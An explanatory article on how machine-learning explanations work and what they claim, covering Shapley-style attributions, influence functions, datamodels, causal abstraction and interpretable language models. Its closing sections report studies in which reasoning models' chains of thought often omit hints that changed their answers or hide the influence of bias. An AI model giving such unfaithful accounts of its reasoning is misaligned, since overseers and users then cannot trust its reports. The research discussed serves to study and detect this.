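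Features that vary together cause a related problem. Without the case (1, 0), A and B would be identical in every remaining record, and neither DFAX nor cohort Shapley could distinguish a model that uses A from one that uses B. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019), which introduced cohort Shapley, presents this as a strength because identical features always get equal scores, while under other methods their scores may depend on accidents of training. The two thermometers in the earlier example, which always agree, would each get half the credit however the model weights them. This suits someone interested in how temperature is related to the predictions, but not an engineer who wants to know what will happen if one thermometer breaks.

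According to the 2019 paper, cohort Shapley does not escape Kumar and colleagues' catch-22, because adding a copy of B to the records would change A's score. DFAX avoids this particular effect because it scores each feature separately.

### Small cohorts and many features

With more features, cohorts quickly become small. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 cases and its features are independent, each with three equally common bands. On average, about 1,111 cases match the explained case on two features, 41 match on five, and between one and two match on eight. When a cohort contains only one case, cohort Shapley has the same problem that exact matching had on the diabetes data. Cohorts shrink more slowly if the features are correlated, but Mase and colleagues acknowledge that the averages become hard to estimate as the number of features grows.

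Wider bands keep the cohorts larger but make the comparison cruder. In the COMPAS analysis, everyone aged 25 to 45 counted as similar in age. Mase and colleagues accept that choosing the bands burdens the user. They still prefer it to having another opaque model estimate the missing values, because a defendant can at least see whom the method compared her with and object to that choice.

They also measure the uncertainty from having a limited sample by repeating the calculation many times, each time giving every case a random weight, and observing how much the scores vary. Every case keeps some weight, so the method works even for one person's scores. In the COMPAS data, individual scores were more uncertain than group averages. This uncertainty matters only for claims about a larger population, because a score that just summarizes the recorded defendants has no sampling error.

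DFAX examines one feature at a time, so it doesn't need cases that match on several features, but it also misses interactions between features. If a model perfectly predicted the disease in the earlier example, which affects people with exactly one of two gene variants, DFAX would give both variants a score of 0 for everyone, because each variant is equally common among the sick and the healthy.

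The two-sensor example shows a milder version of the same problem. The alarm sounds when the readings add up to more than 0. For the readings (2, −1), DFAX with the exact densities gives the first sensor about 0.17. It gives the second sensor 0 for every reading, because that sensor's readings have the same distribution whether or not the alarm sounds. Someone who concluded that the second reading doesn't matter would wrongly expect the alarm to sound at (2, −3).

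### Which records?

Explanations based on data can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose that a ninth case arrives with A = 0 and B = 1, for which the original model returns 0. For (1, 1), the explanations now change as follows:

| Explanation for (1, 1) | Eight cases | Nine cases |
|---|---|---|
| Does A = 1 settle the output in the data? | Yes | Yes |
| Does B = 1 settle the output in the data? | Yes | No |
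| Cohort Shapley for A and B | 0.19, 0.19 | 0.32, 0.12 |
| DFAX for A and B | 1, 0.8 | 1, 0.55 |

The old explanations remain true of the old records, and a defender can say that the new ones describe different data. But when the bank told an applicant that her insurance settled the decision, she probably took this as a statement about the bank's policy. That policy has not changed, and it never depended on her insurance.

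A provider could also mislead through its choice of records. A bank that doesn't want A to stand out could leave out the case (1, 0), and then even DFAX would assign A and B equal importance. Every statement in the explanation would still be true of the records the bank used. Applicants could expose the omission by running the model on inputs they chose themselves, but they may not have access to the model, and the proposal does not require the bank to grant it.

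When the population changes gradually, the problem is harder to notice. Li and Ting's definition assumes that the dataset and the explained case come from the same distribution, so it doesn't apply once they no longer do. Bassan and colleagues use a fixed dataset in place of the true distribution when that is too hard to approximate, and they face the same problem if the dataset goes out of date.

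Mase and colleagues see an opportunity in this, because cohort Shapley also works on data the model was not trained on. A hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere could compute explanations from its own patients' data once it has the model's predictions for them. If the Shapley scores differ from those at the original hospital, the difference comes from the mix of patients, since the model is the same. The hospital would still have to run the model on altered records to find out how it responds when only a patient's blood pressure changes.

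## Can a prediction be explained by the training examples behind it?

Explanations computed from recorded predictions treat past cases as a sample of what the model does. Training examples can also explain a prediction as its causes, because the model's parameters were learned from them. Training data attribution looks for the examples that influenced a prediction, in the basic sense that the prediction would have been different if they had been missing from the training data. Checking this requires training another model without those examples.

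### Removing one example

Let f_D(x) be the prediction for x by a model trained on a dataset D of n examples. The leave-one-out effect of an example z is

f_{D without z}(x) − f_D(x)

Computing this for every example takes n further training runs, which is too slow for most models. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, therefore adapted a technique from robust statistics that needs only one trained model. They treat removal as a gradual process in which the weight of z in training falls from 1/n to 0. The influence function measures how fast the parameters θ change at the start of this process and assumes that the rate stays the same:

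change in θ ≈ (1/n) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

Here L is the loss, which measures how badly the model fits an example, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the parameters. H is the Hessian, the curvature of the average loss over the training data. An example has a large influence if the model fits it badly, or if the other examples do little to constrain the parameters.

A minimal example is a model that returns its single parameter θ for every input. Training minimises the average of ½(y − θ)² over the labels 0, 1 and 5, so the model returns their mean, 2. Without the 5 it would return 0.5, so the leave-one-out effect is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. The influence function estimates this effect from the gradient at the label 5, which is 2 − 5 = −3, and the curvature, which is 1. With three training examples, the estimate is ⅓ · (−3) = −1.

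The estimate is too small because each bit of weight taken from the 5 lowers the prediction more as the total weight shrinks. Halving the weight of the 5 lowers the prediction by 0.6, from 2 to 1.4, and removing the other half lowers it by another 0.9. With n labels, the true effect is n/(n − 1) times the estimate, so with 1,000 labels the error is about 0.1%.

The error can be much larger when a group of examples is removed. Without the 0 and the 1, the model would return 5, an increase of 3, but the two influence estimates sum to only 1. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) corrects each example's estimate before adding them, which gives 1.5 here. It reports that influence functions typically underestimate the effect of removing a group. A Newton step, which uses the curvature of only the remaining data, gives exactly 3 in this example. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function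 Data Attributions* (2025) found Newton steps substantially more accurate than influence functions in its experiments, especially for larger removals.

Even exact measurements of the effect of removing each training example alone can miss the effect of removing a group, for the same reason that LOCO gives each of two duplicate sensors a value of 0. If a bank's model copies the outcome of the most similar past applicant and the records contain that applicant twice, each copy has a leave-one-out effect of zero, but removing both may reverse the decision. The same fact can also appear in many of a language model's training documents, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) introduces a benchmark that varies this redundancy separately from other properties of the training text.

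### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, deal with groups by retraining on a very large scale. For a fixed input x, they train models on many random subsets S of the training data and record each model's output for x. They then fit a linear function that predicts the output from which examples are in the subset:

g(S) = w₀ + the sum of wⱼ over all examples j in S

A penalty on large weights sets many of them to zero. The method resembles the version of LIME that switches features off, but it switches off training examples instead. The resulting claim is that g(S) is close to the average output of models trained on S, for subsets drawn the same way.

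Ilyas and colleagues ran their main experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. They trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of these images. The datamodels predicted a network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. To test the datamodels, they took new random halves, trained 100 networks on each, and averaged this difference for each half. The correlation between predicted and actual averages was above 0.99.

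They also removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images from the full training set, which is a harder test because the datamodels had been fitted using only smaller training sets. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for a collection of satellite images.

However, a high correlation doesn't mean that the predicted effects are the right size. In the example with three labels, the subsets of two labels have means of 0.5, 2.5 and 3. A datamodel with w₀ = 1 and weights of −0.5, 0 and 2 for the labels 0, 1 and 5 reproduces all three means, and the penalty favours it because it does so with the smallest weights. Yet it implies that removing the 5 from the full set would lower the output by 2, when the actual drop is 1.5. The error arises because subsets of one size contain no information about how the output depends on the size of the training set.

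Datamodels can also identify a small group of training images that a prediction depends on. Ilyas and colleagues searched for such groups for 300 test images. For about half of them, removing 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images was enough to make networks misclassify the test image on average, and for a fifth, removing fewer than 40 was enough. They confirmed the misclassification by retraining for over 90% of the 300 test images. An explanation of this kind makes a clear causal claim: without these training images, networks trained in this way would usually misclassify this test image. Anyone with the data and enough computing power can check it.

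### What influence functions estimate in neural networks

The derivation of influence functions assumes that training finds a unique best set of parameters, which is generally false for neural networks. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between the estimated change in loss from removing a training example and the actual change after retraining without it. But the network had only 2,616 parameters, they tested only the 100 most influential examples, and they started retraining from the trained parameters.

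Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared influence estimates with three different targets, using randomly chosen training examples. These are the correlations for networks trained on handwritten digits:

| Network | Retraining from the original starting point | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
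| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The last column needs some explanation. Bae and colleagues divide the mismatch between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. Three of them arise because the calculation describes a different procedure from retraining:

- It starts from the trained parameters, while retraining starts afresh and may end up somewhere else.
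- It includes a damping term λ, added to make H invertible, which keeps the parameters close to their old values.
- It leaves out the effect of further training. Developers usually stop before the loss reaches its minimum, so retraining from the trained parameters also improves the fit to all the other examples.

The other two parts are real approximation errors. One comes from assuming a constant rate of change, as with the three labels, and the other from computing H⁻¹ only roughly. Bae and colleagues found that the first three parts dominated in all the networks they studied.

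They then defined a target that includes the first three parts, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the set of parameters θ′ that minimises

(average mismatch with the trained model's predictions) − (1/n) · L(z, θ′) + (λ/2) · ‖θ′ − θ‖²

The first term keeps the predictions on the training data as they were, the second makes the fit to z worse, and the third keeps the parameters close to the old ones. For the three labels with λ = 1, removing the 5 in this sense lowers the prediction by 0.6. The influence function with the same damping gives 0.5, which is close to 0.6 but far from the leave-one-out effect of 1.5.

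Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give accurate answers to "a different question". *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) therefore uses the PBRF as its target. Whether this substitute is good enough depends on the user. It may be enough for a developer looking for suspicious training examples. But a novelist who wants to know whether a language model could have written a passage without her book is asking about a model that was never trained on the book, and the PBRF describes a slightly adjusted version of one that was.

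### Training as a random draw

Training usually starts from random parameters and processes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. If one run includes an example and another leaves it out, their predictions may therefore differ in one pair of runs but not in the next. Predictions may also differ between two runs on identical data.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as drawing a model from a distribution that depends on the dataset. The influence of an example is then the difference between the distributions with and without it. Comparing their means is only one way to measure that difference. Suppose every run gives an applicant a risk of 0.5, but without a certain example half of the runs give her 0.2 and the other half 0.8. Removing the example leaves the mean unchanged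 but makes her result depend on chance. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found an example whose removal shifted the mean only modestly but made the outputs much more variable.

They also reinterpret the poor agreement with retraining: "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy." Removing one example from a large dataset shifts the distribution very little, so it takes many runs to detect the shift. If outputs vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the example shifts their mean by 0.001, it takes about 20,000 independent runs with the example and as many without it to reduce the standard error to half the shift. This noise may explain some of the low correlations in Bae and colleagues' comparison. More runs would not remove the effect of damping, though, so the two accounts are compatible.

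Later papers mostly accept that the target should be an average or a distribution. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) averages the leave-one-out effect over training runs and compares this average to an average treatment effect, which is what a medical trial estimates. *LoRIF* (2026) measured such averages for the language model GPT2-small. Testing the removal of each of 50 examples with 50 random seeds took 2,550 training runs, even though the runs with and without an example shared starting parameters and data order to reduce noise.

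The attribution scores are also random. *f-INE* (2025) shows that scores from influence functions and two related methods change when the training data are shuffled. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) adds that researchers typically use one retrained model to test the scores for many inputs, so the errors for these inputs are correlated. Testing a thousand inputs on one retrained model therefore provides less evidence than a thousand independent tests.

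However, people sometimes want to explain the output of one particular model rather than an average over possible models, as when that model has rejected their application. *MAGIC* (2025) proposes single-model attribution for such cases. This method holds the randomness of training fixed so that only the weights of the training examples can change the output. The attribution then describes what the same training run would have produced without a given example.

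Both versions take the rest of the dataset as given. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that this assumption fails if the model's behaviour affects which data it receives later. For example, a bank only finds out whether people repay if it lends to them. Removing one early borrower from the training data could change whom the bank accepts, and so change many later training examples.

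### Language models

For large language models, evidence is mixed on whether influence scores match the effects of removing data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of filtering or reweighting the data. Full retraining usually takes too much compute, so *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) relies mainly on the tail-patch score, which is based on training the finished model a little more on the selected examples. This again changes the question, from the effect of removing examples to the effect of training on them more. The two effects can differ in size. For example, adding a second 5 to the labels 0, 1 and 5 raises the mean by 0.75, while removing the only 5 lowers it by 1.5.

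Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions by retraining language models. The models resembled GPT-2 and learned from up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which is very little by current standards. For each grammatical pattern or fact, the researchers removed the training sentences that contained it and trained a second model on the rest. For each test item that only the first model got right, they counted how many of the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores contained the pattern or fact.

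For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% did. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the best result with the largest model was 30%, while a simple keyword search reached 100%. For facts, the best result was 35%. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact named only one of the two things it relates, and 19% named both. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, for example, a sentence might name Paris but not France.

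These percentages measure relevance, which isn't the same as influence. A sentence about Paris alone may have helped the model complete "The capital of France is", and removing it might lower the probability of the right answer. The full Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the tested facts. The second model, trained without the sentences that Sindlinger and colleagues had removed, still got all but 261 of those facts right, so the obvious sentences were often unnecessary. But the researchers trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

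### Showing similar cases

When we explain a prediction by similar cases, such as the past borrowers most like a rejected applicant, we claim only that these cases resemble hers by some measure and had certain outcomes. We don't claim anything about what the model would have predicted if trained without them. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that we can give such explanations for any type of model, but that they are meaningful only if the similarity measure is. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) treats similarity and influence as different measures of relevance, suited to different types of explanation.

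The two meanings are largely the same if the model predicts by looking up the most similar cases, but in other models they can differ widely. Koh and Liang studied a network that distinguishes dogs from fish, and some of the training images that most helped it recognise a certain fish were pictures of dogs. In another model, a training image of a handwritten 7 made the model worse at recognising a different 7. A search for similar images would not have found the dogs or shown that the first 7 was harmful.

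*OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that searches trillions of training tokens for passages that match a language model's answer word for word, which takes about 4.5 seconds per answer. A match proves that the passage was in the training data, which may be all a user wants to know, but the model might have written the same words without that passage. Common phrases occur in many documents, and a model can also put together a sentence it never saw whole.

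### Mislabelled emails and missing children

Influence scores are useful for finding errors in the training data. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails marked as spam or not spam. They then ranked the emails by how much removing each one would increase the loss on that same email. A mislabelled email tends to rank high, because the other emails support the opposite label. Checking the emails in this order repaired the dataset faster than checking them at random or starting with those with the highest loss. The scores don't need to give accurate effect sizes for this use. They only need to rank many of the errors near the top, because a person then checks each label.

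In another test, they trained a model on about 20,000 diabetes patients to predict who would return to hospital. They had removed most of the children from the training data, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then made wrong predictions for many other children. For one of these predictions, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The model's coefficients did not show the cause as clearly, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the feature for being a child.

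Similar cases would not have revealed this problem as directly, but they can support other conclusions. A doctor can compare her patient with earlier ones and learn from what happened to them, even if the model is poor. She may also notice a difference that isn't in the records.

Influential and similar training examples do not show which input features a prediction depends on. A model that always returns the mean of its training labels 0, 1 and 5 ignores its input, so every feature has a slope of zero, yet the label 5 has a large influence on every prediction. Similar examples usually share many features with the input, but the model may use only one of those features.

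Koh and Liang traced the hospital's problem to a feature by estimating how the loss would change if the records of the four children in the training data were altered. The entry for being a child contributed strongly. But these estimates concern the features of the training cases. To find out whether the model would give the misjudged child a different prediction if her record described her as an adult, one still has to run the model on the altered record.

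## What do explanations from a model's internals, or in its own words, claim?

Running a model on an altered record shows what it returns but not how it computes the answer, because two programs can reach the same outputs by different steps. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability therefore describe the model's computation as a simple algorithm and test that description by changing the model's internal states directly.

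### Swapping internal states

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a network that takes three whole numbers from 0 to 9, x, y and z, and returns their sum. The hypothesis is that the network adds x and y and then adds z, as a person might, with its activations (the values its units compute) representing x + y at one place, L1, and z at another, L2.

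To test this, one runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the activations at L1, then runs it on (1, 2, 3) with the recorded activations in place of the original ones at L1. If L1 represents x + y, the network should now return (4 + 5) + 3 = 12 instead of (1 + 2) + 3 = 6. Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention.

The explanation is true if every possible swap, at L1 and at L2, gives the output that the algorithm predicts. With 1,000 possible inputs, there are a million pairs to test at each location. A single swap may not show what L1 represents. The network would also return 12 if L1 represented y + z (because 1 + 5 + 6 = 12) or x + z (because 4 + 2 + 6 = 12). Recording L1 for (4, 7, 9) instead distinguishes the three hypotheses, because the output would be 14 if L1 represented x + y, 17 if it represented y + z, and 15 if it represented x + z.

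*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares such hypotheses in GPT-2 small, an early language model, after training it to add three numbers. For each layer, it tests whether the model has added none of the numbers yet, one of the three possible pairs, or all three. The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the output the hypothesis predicts.

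An attribution would give L1 and L2 one score each, whereas an explanation that passes specifies what L1 represents and what the network does with it. Such an explanation also provides more information than a probe, a second model that researchers train to read some quantity from the activations. A probe may find z at L1 even if the network never uses z from there. The swap would reveal this, because the output would still depend on the original input's z. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the idea into a general theory, which it presents as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

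### Many explanations of one small network

The method gives an explanation a clear truth condition, but several explanations may meet it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for all the explanations of a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

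Méloux and colleagues tried the two strategies that researchers use on larger models. The first looks for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right outputs when the rest is removed, and then interprets its neurons. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. The second strategy starts from an algorithm and looks for the places in the network that implement it. They tested only two algorithms by hand. Both passed every swap, and the team found 159 ways of locating them in the network.

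Two interpretations can both fit the same neuron. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. If we count anything above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes "at least one input is on". If we count only values above 1.5, it computes "both inputs are on".

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions.

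Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with two units, A and B, which both copy the input X. The output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The network still works if we set either A or B to 0 throughout, so there are two equally small circuits. In this case, changing one unit at a time identifies the right circuit. When X is 1, setting A to 0 in the full network leaves the output at 1, but the circuit with only A would return 0. Only the circuit with both units predicts the results of all such changes.

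Stating the claims more carefully removes part of the conflict. A alone is enough to produce the right output, and so is B alone, just as one patient's diagnosis can have several sufficient reasons. It doesn't follow that the network computes its output through A and not through B. But more careful wording doesn't reconcile the two XOR algorithms, since both passed the stricter test of swapping states.

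Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that explanations need not be unique if they let people predict and control the model. They note that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. They concede that their networks are toy models, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

Newer work on language models suggests that it doesn't vanish, but the results differ on how much it matters:

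- *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds different circuits for the same task in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and reports that they implement the same function.
- *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies the defensible choices an analyst can make and finds that the resulting circuits are not interchangeable.
- *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected neuron groups in three families of models. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

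There is also a theoretical reason to expect alternative circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can all be faithful to the same behaviour. A large network has so many possible circuits that some must produce almost the same internal result, and if the model's answer scores clearly higher than the others, a small difference in that result doesn't change the answer. An auditor can rely on any of these circuits if they all perform the same function, but otherwise her conclusion may depend on which one the analyst happened to report.

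### Mappings that do the work themselves

In most networks, a quantity such as x + y is spread over a whole layer rather than confined to a few neurons. Researchers therefore look for it with an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between two inputs and convert the result back into activations. Most studies use a linear map, such as a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear.

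Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without the restriction, whenever a network and an algorithm solve the same task, some alignment map makes every swap come out as the algorithm predicts. The main assumptions are that each layer's activations still identify the input exactly and that every layer can be set to produce any of the possible outputs. There must also be only countably many inputs, as with texts, and the network must have enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's steps.

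The reason is roughly that the map can carry out the algorithm itself. Since the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from them and compute whatever the algorithm would have computed. After the swap, it can produce activations that lead to the required output. The explanation then passes every test, even though the algorithm is in the map rather than the network.

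Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. In one task, a language model completes sentences like "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave the bag to", where the answer is "Anna". The proposed algorithm determines which name occurs twice and returns the other. They tested models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the larger ones had learned the task. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm fitted models of every size. It even reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models with random parameters.

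Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only after the largest model was fully trained, and their accuracy improved as the model got better at the task. This seems to favour linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn that intuition into a formal argument. In a different task, where a small network compared pairs of inputs, linear maps worked less well in the third layer, while non-linear maps worked almost perfectly in all three. Whether an analyst found the relevant quantities easily in the third layer would therefore have depended on the kind of map they used.

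The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues liken it to extreme overfitting, and one of their experiments supports this: interchange intervention accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data. A map that had found the general role of the repeated name should also have worked for new names.

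Another reply is that restricting the maps to linear ones may be enough in practice. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks have done so. But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead, because they can connect causally unrelated features and so imitate the variable the researcher is looking for. In one of its tasks, a more flexible linear map made it look as if the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural.

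Access to the internals therefore doesn't determine what an explanation means. "The network computes x + y at L1" is a definite claim only if one also specifies which maps are allowed, which swaps the claim covers and which inputs it holds for.

### Predicting behaviour on new data

The failure on new names suggests a different standard, under which an interpretation could count as successful if it predicts what the model does with inputs that weren't used to find it. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a translation model trained on data in which all the doctors are men and no other men appear. One neuron is active whenever the model chooses a masculine word. It might respond to doctors, which would suggest a bias, or to men, which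 would not. Both readings fit the training data, so telling them apart requires a new input, such as a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this standard on 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each one learned to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted the training data equally well:

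- Equal count: accept the string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses.
- Nesting: accept it only if, in addition, no closing parenthesis comes before the opening one it belongs to.

The training data contained strings that satisfy both rules, such as "(())", and strings that satisfy neither. All 270 models classified new strings of these kinds almost perfectly. The researchers then tested the models on strings like "))((", which satisfy only the first rule. Many models accepted nearly all of these strings, and others rejected nearly all. A small third group classified strings by their first symbol.

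Li and colleagues wanted to predict which rule a model followed without using the unusual strings. They looked at its attention heads, which determine how much weight the model gives to each symbol. In some models, certain heads distinguished positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Models with a head that did this on the ordinary strings usually followed the nesting rule. One-layer models never had such a head and never learned the rule.

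Li and colleagues tested whether these models use the heads to check the nesting by forcing all heads to weight every symbol equally. Some models got worse at applying the nesting rule, as expected if they used the heads this way, but models with the most common kind of head got better at it. These heads had been suppressing the rule, even though they predicted its presence. In a second experiment, 79 models turned statements into questions. A similar attention pattern predicted the rule, but removing the pattern had almost no effect.

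Models with such a head usually followed the nesting rule, even though in many of them the head did not implement it. The head can therefore predict a model's behavior without causing it, as a falling barometer predicts a storm. Establishing this pattern across a population of models required training hundreds of them and knowing in advance which rules they might have learned, which nobody can do for a large commercial model.

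Someone who already has the unusual strings can also find the rule by running the model on them, as the researchers did to check their predictions. Looking at the internals is more useful when nobody knows which inputs will cause problems.

The experiment also shows that a component may look unimportant in causal tests on familiar data and still determine what the model does on other data. Removing the attention patterns reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average but changed the answers to unusual strings considerably. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24).

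### Training a model to fit its explanations

Instead of searching a finished model for an explanation, developers can train a model for which certain explanations are bound to hold. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, do this with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. They call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions. Agreement requires that the scores predict how the output changes when someone intervenes on the model:

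| actual change − predicted change | ≤ ξ

where the bars denote absolute value and ξ is a tolerance chosen in advance. Validity requires that the interventions are of a kind that the model encountered in training.

Validity is meant to solve the problem of off-distribution inputs, which are unlike the model's training data. Steerling-8B measures how much a word matters by replacing it with a mask, a symbol for a missing word, and recording how much the output score falls. A text with such a gap may be off-distribution for an ordinary language model, but Steerling-8B learned to write by filling in masked words, so it was trained on many texts with gaps.

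The model also has a layer of concepts, with labels that come from a library of more than 33,000. The score of each possible next word is a sum:

score = contributions of the concepts + a remainder

Suppose the score for "goal" is 2.0, of which 1.2 comes from the concept "sport". Switching that concept off in this layer lowers the score to exactly 0.8. This follows from how the model calculates the score, so no experiment is needed to establish it.

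The guarantee applies only to the last step, from concepts to words, and not to the many earlier steps that determine which concepts are active. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable. A concept's label may also be incomplete. In their example, the concept labeled "sports" contains information about gender too. Its contribution is still correct, but a reader who sees only the label would not learn that gender played a part. They therefore require separate evidence that the labels describe the concepts accurately and that the remainder is small.

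Scores for single words also don't determine the effect of masking several words together. Two mentions of the same city can each get a score of zero, like the duplicate sensors under LOCO, even though masking both would change the answer. A definition of agreement therefore has to specify whether the interventions include masking several words at once.

According to its developers' own measurements, Steerling-8B performs within about 10% of similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, and the penalty for adding the concept layer did not grow with the size of the model. If these results hold up, they are evidence against the view that a language model must be opaque to be useful, but they provide little evidence about the largest models, which are far more capable.

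### Explanations in sentences

*From Explainable to Explained AI* (Schirris, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as a natural-language description that predicts the model's output. Its example is a classifier meant to tell cows from camels. "It distinguishes meadows from deserts" is a good explanation if it correctly predicts that the classifier will call a cow in a desert a camel.

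They applied this to a model that estimates bowel cancer patients' risk from tissue images. They derived the explanation from earlier analyses, and it included the claims that aggressive tumour growth raises the risk score and that well-organised tissue and immune cells lower it. They first looked for counterexamples by moving the image window slightly to bring a particular feature into view. Including healthy glands raised the score, although the explanation implied that it should fall.

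In a second test, the language model GPT-4o described each of 132 images and then used an explanation to predict whether the risk score was high or low. The table gives the probability that it ranked a high-risk image above a low-risk one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Explanation given to GPT-4o | All 132 images | The 29 most extreme images |
|---|---|---|
| Camels raise the score, cows lower it | 0.55 | 0.60 |
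| Tumour cells raise it, immune cells lower it | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| The reverse | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| The detailed explanation | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The test distinguished a sensible explanation from an absurd one, but not a detailed explanation from a crude one. Schirris and colleagues acknowledge that poor predictions may be due to the reader, GPT-4o, rather than the explanation, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The absurd explanation is a useful control because a reader with medical knowledge might predict the scores fairly well without an explanation.

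Language models can also explain their own answers. Madsen and colleagues point out that ordinary training does not ensure that such an explanation matches the computation behind the answer. An explanation that the model writes after its answer can't have influenced that answer. The model writes a chain of thought before the answer and then uses it as input, so the chain can influence the answer, but the answer may also depend on things that the chain leaves out.

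Training can tie an explanation's words to the model's computation. *CAuSE* (2025) describes a system that generates explanations for classifiers of images and text. Its training includes interchange interventions, which push the explaining model to respond to swapped internal states as the classifier does. This goes beyond training on explanations that people wrote, but it doesn't guarantee that every sentence is true.

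### Does the text mention what changed the answer?

Researchers often test a chain of thought by adding a hint to the question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model answers A without the hint and C with it, the hint changed the answer. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) did this with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Developers have since replaced both models, so these percentages don't show how often current models mention such hints. With any model, the method covers only influences that the researchers thought of and planted.

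Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, instead examine concepts already in the question, such as a person's gender or a patient's symptom. For each concept, they estimate how much the model's answers change when another language model rewrites the question with a different value for it, and how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered. The explanations are faithful to the extent that these two estimates correlate across concepts. This test can catch false claims as well as omissions. Matton and colleagues found explanations that hid the influence of social bias, and explanations of medical answers that were misleading about which evidence had mattered.

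Both tests compare the text with known influences. In 2026, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* proposed testing instead whether a reader can use the text to predict the model's answers to related questions. It reports that the explanations of recent models do help with such predictions. This is compatible with the omissions that Chen, Benton and colleagues found, because an explanation may describe the model's usual criteria well enough to improve most predictions and still leave out the professor's remark that decided one case. Some explanations can therefore mislead the reader even when the average improvement is large.

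### Why an omission does not reveal the true reason

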